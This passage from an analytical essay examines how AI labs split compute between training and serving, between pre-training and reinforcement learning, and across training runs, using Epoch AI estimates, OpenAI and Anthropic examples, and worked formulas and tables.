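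Ord also points out that if a lab improves performance by using 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. But a lab can vary the amount of inference from task to task, using a thousand times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question. Pre-training a larger model instead increases the compute needed for every question.

### The argument for comparable budgets

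Epoch AI uses these exchanges to argue that labs should spend similar amounts on training and inference. Let T be the compute for training a model and I the total compute for serving it. Suppose that performance stays the same as long as

**T^a × I^b = K**

where K is a constant, and a and b reflect how much performance depends on each kind of compute. The lab wants to make T + I as small as possible. If it increases training by 1%, it can reduce inference by about a/b percent. The increase costs 1% of T and saves a/b percent of I. The lab should keep enlarging the run until the cost equals the saving, which happens when

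**T/I = a/b**

With equal exponents, a tenfold increase in training compute allows a tenfold cut in inference compute. In Epoch's example, a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. It could get the same performance by using 10 units for each, which would reduce the total from 101 to 20. Any other split that gives the same performance uses more compute.

If a is 2 and b is 1, ten times as much training allows a hundredfold cut in inference, and the best ratio is two units of training to one of inference. A lab that uses 150 units for each can increase training to about 189 and cut inference to about 94.5, for a total of about 283.5 instead of 300. Equal budgets therefore use less than 6% more compute than the best split.

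Total compute is similarly insensitive to the split when the exponents are equal. A lab that spends twice as much on one use as on the other needs only 6% more compute than the minimum. It needs 25% more at a ratio of 4 and 74% more at a ratio of 10. The argument gives a strong reason to avoid very uneven budgets but little reason to prefer a ratio of 1 to a ratio of 2.

The measured exchanges suggest exponents that are fairly close. Overtraining uses 16 times as much training compute to cut inference compute fivefold, which would put training's best share at about 37%. The row for repeated sampling with few answers would put it at about 59%. These figures are averages over the whole range of each exchange, but the best ratio depends on the exchange rate at the lab's current position. If the argument fails, Epoch AI thinks the most likely reason is that a lab has already used up every known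 way of saving inference compute. Further training would then save little, and inference could continue to use much more compute than training.

### Testing the argument on OpenAI's spending

OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final training runs in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Inference spending was almost four times as high, which is within the factor of ten that Epoch's argument allows. If doubling training compute made it possible to halve inference compute without losing performance, OpenAI could have cut the combined cost by about 18% by making roughly that change.

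But the two figures cover different models, since most of the training cost was for GPT-4.5, which customers couldn't use until 2025. If we leave out GPT-4.5 and add about $32 million for GPT-4, which customers were still using, inference cost about fifteen times as much as training. On that comparison, OpenAI spent far less on training than it should have according to the argument.

Experiments change the prediction, because the formula covers only the training of one model. If a larger final run needs proportionally more experiments, each extra dollar for the run costs the lab more than a dollar. With c standing for total research spending per dollar of final training, the best ratio becomes

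**T/I = a/(b × c)**

At OpenAI in 2024, c was about 10, so with equal exponents, spending on final training should be a tenth of spending on inference. The observed ratio was 0.27 with GPT-4.5 included and about 0.07 without it, which puts the prediction between the two. The right value of c is probably below 10, because much research also benefits later models and would be needed whatever the size of the current one. The argument is consistent with OpenAI's spending but too imprecise to show whether the final runs were the right size.

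A lab that replaces its models quickly has reason to train each one less. With equal exponents, the best amount of training grows with the square root of the number of tokens customers will use, so a model that stays in service for a quarter as long should get half as much training. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and, according to its *Model Release Notes*, removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March. The pre-training may stay useful for longer than these dates suggest, because a lab can build several versions on it.

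A lab also has to choose the model's size before it knows how many people will use it. If it plans to use equal amounts of compute for training and inference, and demand turns out to be ten times its forecast, it will use ten times as much compute for inference as for training. The lab may then appear to have undertrained its model, even though it only misjudged demand. Epoch AI's argument assumes perfect foresight, which Epoch AI acknowledges is unrealistic.

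None of this explains why final runs would grow more slowly than the fleet, because the best shares stay the same as long as the exponents and c do. A lab that overtrains a small model because of heavy demand actually uses more training compute than it otherwise would for the same quality. The trade-off can make final runs lag only if inference becomes more valuable relative to training. Reasoning models probably had that effect from late 2024, but it would have to be very large, since a/b would have to drop from 1 to about 0.11 for training's share to fall from 50% to 10%.

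### Why chips can't move freely between uses

The formula treats compute as a single pool, but customer demand varies through the day. A lab with 100,000 chips might need 60,000 for serving at the busiest hour, 30,000 at the quietest and 45,000 on average. A training run that lasts for months could rely on only 40,000 chips, because serving needs the other 60,000 at the busiest hour. On average, 15,000 of those 60,000 would be free, and the lab could use them for short experiments, synthetic data or the inference inside reinforcement learning, all of which it can stop when demand rises.

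Lower prices can move some demand to quieter hours. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists a 50% discount for requests sent through OpenAI's Batch API, which handles work that can wait.

Answering quickly also takes extra capacity. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, and for a single user this takes much longer than the arithmetic. Serving many users at once lets them share each read, but each of them may wait longer. A lab that promises fast answers has to serve users in smaller groups, so it needs more chips to generate the same number of tokens. OpenAI sells speed separately, through an "Ultrafast" mode in its service for developers that reduces the time between tokens. The rule of two operations per parameter understates how many chips this kind of service needs, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory.

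The network connecting the chips matters more for training than for inference. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so the run works best in one data centre. Ord notes that a lab can easily spread inference across many sites. Ten data centres with 10,000 chips each can serve as many customers as one with 100,000, but they are much less useful for a single large run. A lab's total number of chips can therefore grow quickly without an equal increase in the largest training run they can support.

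### Buying capacity before demand is known

Labs have to order most of their compute long before they need it. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said building or reserving data centres takes one to two years. He argued that a lab therefore decides on its total compute first, and demand then determines how much is left for research.

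Amodei illustrated this with round numbers that he said were not Anthropic's. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half to serve customers and half for research. Serving customers brings in $150 billion, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. The table adds two cases in which the company has bought the same compute but demand is lower or higher than expected.

| Compute needed for serving | Revenue | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
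|---|---|---|---|
| $30bn | $90bn | $70bn | −$10bn |
| $50bn (Amodei's example) | $150bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| $70bn | $210bn | $30bn | $110bn |

The company's researchers have the least compute in the year it makes the most money. A wrong forecast could therefore leave less compute for research, and perhaps for the next flagship model's training run, even if nobody at the lab thought research had become less important.

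With the same numbers, an extra dollar of compute gains $2 if customers need it and loses $1 if they don't, so the lab should buy it if the chance that they'll need it is above one in three. If researchers can get 50 cents of value from each dollar of compute that customers don't need, the threshold falls to one in five. By this reasoning, labs should usually buy more than they expect to need.

Amodei says Anthropic buys less compute because a large enough loss would end the company. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was at an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) contrasted this caution with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the largest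 cloud companies were committing.

Amodei also thought a lab should not put everything it could spare into research. He said that training has logarithmic returns, so each doubling of compute brings roughly the same improvement. Raising research from 50% to 70% of the budget makes the next model only about 1.4 times as large, and the money might do more good in serving customers or hiring engineers. He expected labs to spend a substantial fraction on each use, rather than 5% or 95%. This agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion, though Amodei's 50% covers all research compute, while Epoch's formula covers only the training run.

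Anthropic's accounts don't fully fit his claim that demand determines how compute is divided, because serving's share of compute spending fell even as demand exceeded the company's plans. Anthropic evidently didn't give customers all the compute they would have paid for, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* mentions new usage limits that frustrated many of them. Demand limits how much compute a lab can usefully devote to serving, but the lab's managers still decide how much of that demand to meet.

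### GPT-4.5 as a product

A lab that trains a much larger model may hesitate to keep serving it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as "a very large and compute-intensive model" that does not replace GPT-4o. OpenAI was already unsure whether to keep offering it through the API, which lets developers use the company's models in their own software, saying it had to balance support for current capabilities against building future models.

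SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the price was 30 times GPT-4o's for input and 15 times for output. These ratios can't both reflect the difference in model size, because a model uses the same parameters for input and output. The price may also have included a larger profit margin or been meant to discourage heavy use.

Six weeks later, OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1 at a small fraction of GPT-4.5's price. The table combines the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* page with the prices and test results in the GPT-4.1 announcement.

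| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $75 | $2 |
| Price per million output tokens | $150 | $8 |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 54.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 48.1% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 69.5% | 66.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| Hard instructions (OpenAI's own test) | 54.0% | 49.1% |

GPT-4.5 kept a small lead over GPT-4.1 on some tests, but few developers would pay 19 to 38 times as much for it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July (*GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, 2025). It said GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost and latency". Techzine reported that a spokesperson also said the company was withdrawing GPT-4.5 to prioritize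 building future models.

Developers therefore had access to GPT-4.5 for 137 days, about as long as Epoch AI thinks the final run took. Paying ChatGPT users kept it for another year. In May 2026, OpenAI's release notes announced that it would leave ChatGPT on 27 June, as one of several older models with limited use, so that the company could better serve its newer ones. (A help page from OpenAI for business and education customers gives 26 June.)

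OpenAI's documents confirm that GPT-4.5 was expensive to serve and competed with other work for compute, but they don't show that OpenAI withdrew it from the API because of serving cost alone. OpenAI might have kept it there at a high price if it had been clearly better than cheaper models. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, on the lesson for training rather than serving. He said that pre-training was not the best place to spend compute, since the reasoning model o1 did better on most problems.

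When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it said models like it would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. But larger models cost more per token, and reasoning uses more tokens, so the two costs multiply. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would cost $1.50 at GPT-4.5's output price and 8 cents at GPT-4.1's. A lab that expects its models to reason at length therefore has a strong reason to keep them small, which may have limited the size of flagship models in 2025 more than the number of users did.

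### Signs of too little or too much capacity

A lab that has kept too little compute for serving can limit how much each customer uses. In July 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson noted that even paying ChatGPT users could send GPT-4 only a limited number of messages, and took this as a sign that inference was a bottleneck. But a limit alone doesn't prove a shortage. OpenAI capped developers' use of GPT-4.5 at 125,000 tokens a minute on its lowest paid tier and 2 million on its highest, and says such limits ensure fair and reliable access. New or tighter limits on existing customers are better evidence of a shortage.

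Launch delays are another sign that a lab is short of compute for serving users. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers first and to the much larger group of Plus subscribers a week later. Its announcement gave no reason for this timetable, but Quartz quotes a post by Altman saying the company had wanted to launch to both groups at once and was "out of GPUs". He added that surges in growth are hard to predict.

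Other responses to a shortage are less visible. OpenAI switches paying users to a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, when they reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to its March 2026 release notes. A lab can also make its models reason for less time. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.2 in January 2026, but said that users preferred faster answers, and it reversed one of the cuts, which it said was a mistake. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change is meant to save compute or improve the product. Decisions about where to offer a model are also hard to interpret. An analyst told TechTarget that offering GPT-4.1 only through the API could mean OpenAI was short of compute, but a month later the company added the model to ChatGPT.

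Withdrawing an old model frees compute slowly. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before removing GPT-4.5 from the API. It also brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after withdrawing it, because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to other models (OpenAI, 2026).

Even a lab that forecast demand well and ordered enough capacity may have to limit use if a data centre opens late. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that a lab has under contract from capacity that has power, permits and a working connection.

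Excess serving capacity is harder to see from outside than a shortage. Leaving 10,000 H100s idle at $2 an hour each costs about $175 million a year, so a lab tries to find other work for spare chips. If it gives them to researchers, its accounts show a larger share for research and a smaller profit, just as they would if the lab had planned this. The final training run may not benefit much, because the spare chips could be scattered across several sites or free only at night.

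Higher usage limits can also indicate spare capacity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 29 October 2026 announce that some Pro subscribers will get twice their previous allowance for the programming tool Codex and the Work feature. The increase could be due to new chips, a more efficient model or competition for customers.

A company can also rent its chips to others. Cape Fear Advisors report that SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic covers capacity in two data-centre clusters until May 2029. SpaceX may have built more capacity than it needed for its own models, or Anthropic may have been willing to pay more for the chips than SpaceX could earn by using them for Grok.

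## Dividing training between pre-training and reinforcement learning

A lab also has to divide the compute for its final training run between pre-training and post-training. Epoch AI estimates that until 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Labs then found that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's reasoning with very little compute, and they quickly began to use more reinforcement learning.

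### One cycle of reinforcement learning

In each cycle of reinforcement learning, the model attempts every task in a batch several times, and the training program uses the scores from those attempts to update the model before the next batch.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a small run that taught models with up to 7 billion parameters to plan trips. Each batch contained 32 tasks with eight attempts at each, or 256 attempts in total, and a model could call outside tools up to 60 times per attempt. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, converted the finished plans into structured data so a program could check them against the task's constraints. The run went through 1,000 tasks five times, for a total of 40,000 attempts but only about 156 updates.

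The training method, called GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average for all attempts at the same task. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below, so the update favours whatever the successful attempts did. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average, and the compute used to generate the attempts is wasted. The tasks therefore have to be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes, but not always.

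According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek gave its experimental model R1-Zero one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. These simple checks need little compute, whereas grading a business report usually requires more inference because another model does the grading.

### Why each operation costs more

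In pre-training, chips process long stretches of existing text in parallel, but in reinforcement learning the model first has to write the text one token at a time. The chips spend much of that time reading parameters from memory, as they do when serving users. They may also have to wait for other chips to finish longer attempts, for a tool to respond or for a test to run.

Suppose generation takes two operations per parameter for each token and runs at 5% utilisation, while training takes six and runs at 35%. Generation then accounts for a quarter of the operations but 70% of the chip-time, and utilisation for the whole cycle is 14%. On average, each operation takes 2.5 times as much chip-time as it would in pre-training at 35% utilisation, so a reinforcement learning stage with a tenth of pre-training's FLOP would need a quarter of pre-training's chip-time.

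Reinforcement learning also needs its own experiments. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that labs may have to run many of them in parallel to find out which problems and scoring methods work, and that suitable problems are in limited supply. Labs put a lot of work into creating more. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes expanding the model's checkable training data from mainly mathematics and programming to many other subjects. OpenAI hired experienced professionals to help create examples of office work for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship. This preparation can take far more compute than the final stage, as it did for Olmo 3.

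### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Every earlier GPT model took more training compute than the one before it. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably broke the pattern, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was rising steeply. Its explanation is that new post-training methods let OpenAI get better results from a smaller model. Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers:

| Method | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
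|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200m | $2m | $202m |
| Reasoning methods, similar performance | $20m | $2m | $22m |

These are illustrative estimates, not OpenAI's costs for the two models. Epoch's more detailed figures for GPT-4.5 suggest about $430 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is also rough, because Epoch had limited data and the size of the saving depends on the benchmark.

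The table shows why a lab would turn to post-training first. Epoch thinks tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In the first row, tripling post-training compute costs an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for pre-training.

OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on GPT-4.5 itself, or continued post-training a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiment compute and data to do either. A larger model takes longer and uses more compute on each attempt at a task, in both experiments and the final run. Good post-training data also takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Another large pre-training run would have added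 months.

The cost of a larger final run was probably not the main obstacle, since repeating GPT-4.5's entire run would have taken about 5% of OpenAI's projected research compute spending for 2025. Experiments could have cost much more. If a reinforcement learning stage costs $2 million on a small model, and the lab needs the equivalent of 50 such stages to get the recipe right, the experiments cost $100 million. On a model with ten times as many parameters, the same experiments would cost $1 billion.

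Serving costs gave OpenAI another reason to prefer a small model, but Epoch is unsure how much they mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a cheaper one. All of this is outside interpretation, because OpenAI has not published its reasons.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 also depends on uncertain estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI's estimates of its chips and training dates imply about 2.7×10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, puts it at 100 to 200 times the 3×10^24 FLOP of DeepSeek's models, or 3 to 6×10^26. But Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 6.4×10^25, apparently inferred from test scores. If this lowest estimate is right, a GPT-5 with three times GPT-4's compute would have used about as much as GPT-4.5.

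The higher estimates are more credible. When Epoch tested its method of inferring compute from test scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method is also likely to underestimate the compute used for a model like GPT-4.5, which performed only slightly better than much cheaper models on many tests.

### How large the reinforcement learning stage has become

DeepSeek has published the clearest figures. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training took about 0.2% as much GPU time as pre-training.

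DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model. Epoch AI cites an outside estimate that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6×10^23 FLOP, a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. The estimate assumes that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters in use for each token and eight operations per parameter for generation and training combined, that comes to about 6×10^23 FLOP. However, DeepSeek later reported that training R1 from the base model took about 147,000 H800-hours, or 5.5% of V3's pre-training hours. The share of FLOP was probably even lower, since reinforcement learning tends to perform fewer operations per GPU-hour.

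OpenAI has disclosed how much training compute grew between o1 and o3, but not how it was divided between pre-training and reinforcement learning. A chart in the o3 announcement shows that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which was released four months earlier. The presenters did not explain the axis, but Epoch AI concludes that it almost certainly shows reinforcement learning compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, yet it solved about a quarter of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, which would be very unlikely if that were all its training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* adds that o1's large gains over GPT-4o did not come from using much more training compute.

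xAI made the boldest claim. It said that it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI put the amount at ten times Grok 3's. If "pretraining scale" means equal compute, reinforcement learning made up about half of the run. Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, so the reinforcement learning half would have cost about $245 million. But xAI may only have meant that it used a similar number of chips.

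Outside estimates of training compute do not fit an equal split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6×10^26 FLOP and that all of Grok 4's training took about 5×10^26. If Grok 4's pre-training was as large as Grok 3's, reinforcement learning added less than a tenth. Both estimates depend on vague company statements, so they can't rule out a larger share. R&D World quotes Elon Musk as saying at the launch that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2. On Epoch's figure for Grok 2, that would be 3×10^27 FLOP, six times its estimate for Grok 4, so his claim doesn't clarify the split either.

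| Model | Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% of chip-time, including other post-training | Company disclosure |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5% of chip-time, including other post-training | Company disclosure |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% of FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate from disclosed chip-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% of FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate from the technical report |
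| o1 and o3 | ratio unknown, tenfold growth between them | OpenAI's chart, as Epoch AI reads it |
| Grok 4 | under 10% to about 100% | Outside estimates and xAI's claim |

The estimate for Phi-4-reasoning can be reproduced from the details of its reinforcement learning stage. Microsoft trained the model for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, the total is about 460 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training the 14-billion-parameter model on them takes about 4×10^19 FLOP. Including the compute used to generate the attempts would add a third. The reinforcement learning stage could be this small because Microsoft had first trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's o3-mini. Nvidia did the same for Llama-Nemotron with examples from R1. The ratios of reinforcement learning to pre-training compute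 for these models are therefore poor guides to what a frontier lab needs.

### From a negligible share to most of the run

A small part of a training run can grow very fast without much effect on the total. If pre-training stays the same size:

**growth of the run = 1 + s × (g − 1)**

Here s is reinforcement learning's share of the run before the increase, and g is the factor by which reinforcement learning grows. The table starts from Epoch's old ratio of 100 to 1 and increases reinforcement learning tenfold at each step.

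| Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Total | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

Over the first two tenfold steps, reinforcement learning compute grows a hundredfold while the whole training run only doubles. A lab can release two much better models in this period without a much larger training run. A third tenfold step makes the whole run 5.5 times as large.

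Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the table covers a single year. Labs couldn't keep up that rate for long afterwards, because Epoch AI estimates that total training compute grows only about fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the whole run once it makes up most of it. Reinforcement learning will make up most of the chip-time before it makes up most of the FLOP. At 14% utilisation, it takes as much chip-time as pre-training once it uses 40% as many FLOP.

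OpenAI may have been well into this process by GPT-5. Ord notes that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same performance, and that o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on two tests. He infers that reinforcement learning may have increased tenfold from o3 to GPT-5, as it did from o1 to o3.

His inference is compatible with Epoch's view of GPT-5 only if OpenAI started with little reinforcement learning relative to pre-training. Suppose o1's reinforcement learning took 1% as much compute as its pre-training. Two tenfold increases would bring the ratio to 100% for GPT-5. If GPT-5's pre-training was the same size as GPT-4o's, which Epoch lists as 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the whole run would have used 7.6×10^25 FLOP, well below the higher estimates for GPT-4.5. But if o1 started at 5.5%, like R1, GPT-5 would have used about 2.5×10^26 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-4.5.

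### GPT-6 Astra and the other flagships of 2026

In September 2025, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected the easy gains from reinforcement learning to run out within about a year, while OpenAI was adding many more chips. It also warned that a shortage of good data or reinforcement learning tasks could prevent a larger run.

The prediction was very probably right. OpenAI said that Astra's training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs but would not discuss the model's size or design. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were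 used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells.

OpenAI has not published the run's length or total FLOP, but the number of chips allows a comparison with GPT-4.5. If each chip is worth 2.53 H100s, as Epoch AI assumes for the GB200, Astra's cluster of 100,000 chips is equivalent to 253,000 H100s. It would match GPT-4.5's estimated 213 million H100-hours in 35 days. Even if GPT-4.5 used 100,000 H100s for 165 days, the top of Epoch AI's range, the cluster would match it in 65 days.

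| Length of run on 100,000 GB200s | H100-hours | Compared with GPT-4.5 | FLOP at 35% utilisation, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 213 million | same | 2.7×10^26 |
| 90 days | 546 million | 2.6 times | 6.8×10^26 |
| 150 days | 911 million | 4.3 times | 1.1×10^27 |

Training in 8 bits could double the FLOP figures. A run of three to five months would then fall in the same range as outside estimates for Mythos and Spud, which are about 10^27 FLOP. Of the three models, only Astra's size is supported by a developer's own statements.

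Even a run this large used a modest part of OpenAI's fleet. The equivalent of 253,000 H100s is about 15% of what Epoch thinks OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and the fleet has presumably grown since. GPT-4.5's run used roughly a third of the fleet in mid-2024. Astra's share may have been higher than 15%, because OpenAI gave only a minimum for the number of chips. But Astra would have needed more than twice that minimum to match GPT-4.5's share.

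It is unknown how OpenAI divided Astra's run between pre-training and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without giving amounts. Brockman said much of the compute went into safety and alignment but also gave no figure. Reinforcement learning may grow further, since OpenAI still had its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold in August 2026.

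OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, says that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so OpenAI probably did new pre-training for it. The summary puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, but that is the form's highest category and would also include DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion.

Astra costs developers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5. Newer chips and different profit margins could account for some of the difference, but Astra may well use fewer parameters per token. If so, much of the additional training compute went into more data or more reinforcement learning rather than a larger model.

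### When one model generates another's training data

All these comparisons depend on what counts as a model's training compute. Epoch AI asks whether the figure for a small model should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data. For example, a lab might train a large model with 5×10^26 FLOP, use 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data with it, and train a smaller flagship on that data with 5×10^25 FLOP.

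| What counts | Flagship's training compute |
|---|---|
| Its own training only | 5.0×10^25 |
| Its own training and the generation of its data | 5.1×10^25 |
| Also the training of the larger model | 5.5×10^26 |

Including the larger model multiplies the total here by eleven, while data generation hardly changes it. Outsiders who never see the larger model may conclude that the lab has stopped doing large training runs.

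The problem is common. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models generated training data for Astra. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 depend on each other, because R1 started from V3's base model and DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability from R1-series models to V3 during post-training. V3's 5,000 hours of post-training don't include the compute used to produce that ability. V3's base model is a simpler case because, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek pre-trained it only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data.

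Not every small flagship model was trained with the help of a hidden larger one. According to Epoch AI, Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train" and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. There is no comparable statement about GPT-5.

An analyst who wants to know how many chips a flagship's run occupied should count only its own training, including the inference inside reinforcement learning. The compute needed to reach a certain level of capability also includes the training of the larger model the flagship learned from. A lab may use that larger model to train several others, so its compute should be divided among them to avoid counting it repeatedly. Astra's total, for example, could include the compute for GPT-5.4 directly and again through GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, if they also learned from GPT-5.4. For a lab's total, it is safer to count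 each training run once, whether or not the lab released the model.

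## Choosing between one very large run and several smaller ones

A lab can use its training chips to train one very large model or divide them among several smaller ones. The largest model it could train depends on how many chips it has, what share of them it sets aside and how long the run lasts.

### What OpenAI's fleet could have trained

Suppose OpenAI had given a single run 10% of its fleet for 100 days. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak speed, each H100-equivalent would have performed:

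9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds = 3.4×10^21 FLOP

A tenth of the fleet at the end of 2023 was 10,300 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 3.5×10^25 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for later fleets and larger shares, with multiples of GPT-4's 2×10^25 FLOP in brackets.

| Fleet | 10% for one run | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 3.5×10^25 (1.8) | 8.8×10^25 (4.4) | 1.8×10^26 (8.8) |
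| End of 2024 | 1.3×10^26 (6.6) | 3.3×10^26 (16) | 6.6×10^26 (33) |
| End of 2025 | 6.0×10^26 (30) | 1.5×10^27 (74) | 3.0×10^27 (149) |

A run of GPT-4's size needs about 5,900 H100-equivalents for 100 days. That was nearly 6% of the fleet at the end of 2023 and a third of 1% two years later. Epoch AI says a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of such runs at once. On the assumptions used here, a quarter of those chips could handle about 43 runs at once.

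If GPT-5 used three times GPT-4's compute, it needed the equivalent of 4.5% of the end-of-2024 fleet for 100 days. At 2.5×10^26 FLOP, a high estimate, it needed 19%, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed 76%. Josh You gave a lower estimate in Transformer. He thought OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs in early 2025 and that a 10^27 FLOP run would take at least 200,000 of them, or 40%. But Transformer also cites an estimate that inference used 44% of the total. That would leave 280,000 GPUs for research, and the run would have occupied more than 70% of them.

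Several assumptions behind the table could be wrong. It assumes 40% utilisation, whereas Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training, and at 20% every figure would halve. Reinforcement learning would lower utilisation further. Fewer chips are also available for a run in the middle of a year. A tenth of the roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had by the summer of 2024 would have allowed only 6.8×10^25 FLOP. The fleet estimates may also be too high. Epoch AI would reduce them by up to 30% if OpenAI's gigawatt figures include cooling and other building power.

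Training in 8 bits could in theory double the figures, but the one large run with a published speed gained much less. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large language model, in 8 bits at 390 trillion operations per second on each chip, according to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). That is 20% of the H100's 8-bit peak, or 39% of its 16-bit peak. The table's assumption is therefore close to the speed Meta achieved with 8-bit training.

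### Whether the chips can work as one cluster

The most doubtful assumption is that a lab can train one model on any tenth or half of its fleet, because a large pre-training run works best in one data centre.

OpenAI probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at Goodyear for GPT-4.5. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, that many chips could do a run of 1.4×10^26 to 3.4×10^26 FLOP. A quarter of the end-of-2024 fleet would have filled the site even if it held 100,000 H100s, and half the fleet would have needed at least two such sites. OpenAI therefore probably could not have done the 6.6×10^26 FLOP in the table as a single pre-training run. By 2026, the Texas site where it trained GPT-6 Astra was probably large enough for a run of that size.

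Labs are trying to loosen this limit. In *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis for the research company SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) believe that Meta is connecting several sites in Ohio into one training cluster called Prometheus. They also point out that distant data centres can contribute to reinforcement learning without staying synchronised. Each site can run its own copy of the model and generate attempts at tasks, so the sites only need to exchange finished attempts and updated parameters. The need for a single cluster therefore limits pre-training much more than it limits the run as a whole.

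### The case for one very large run

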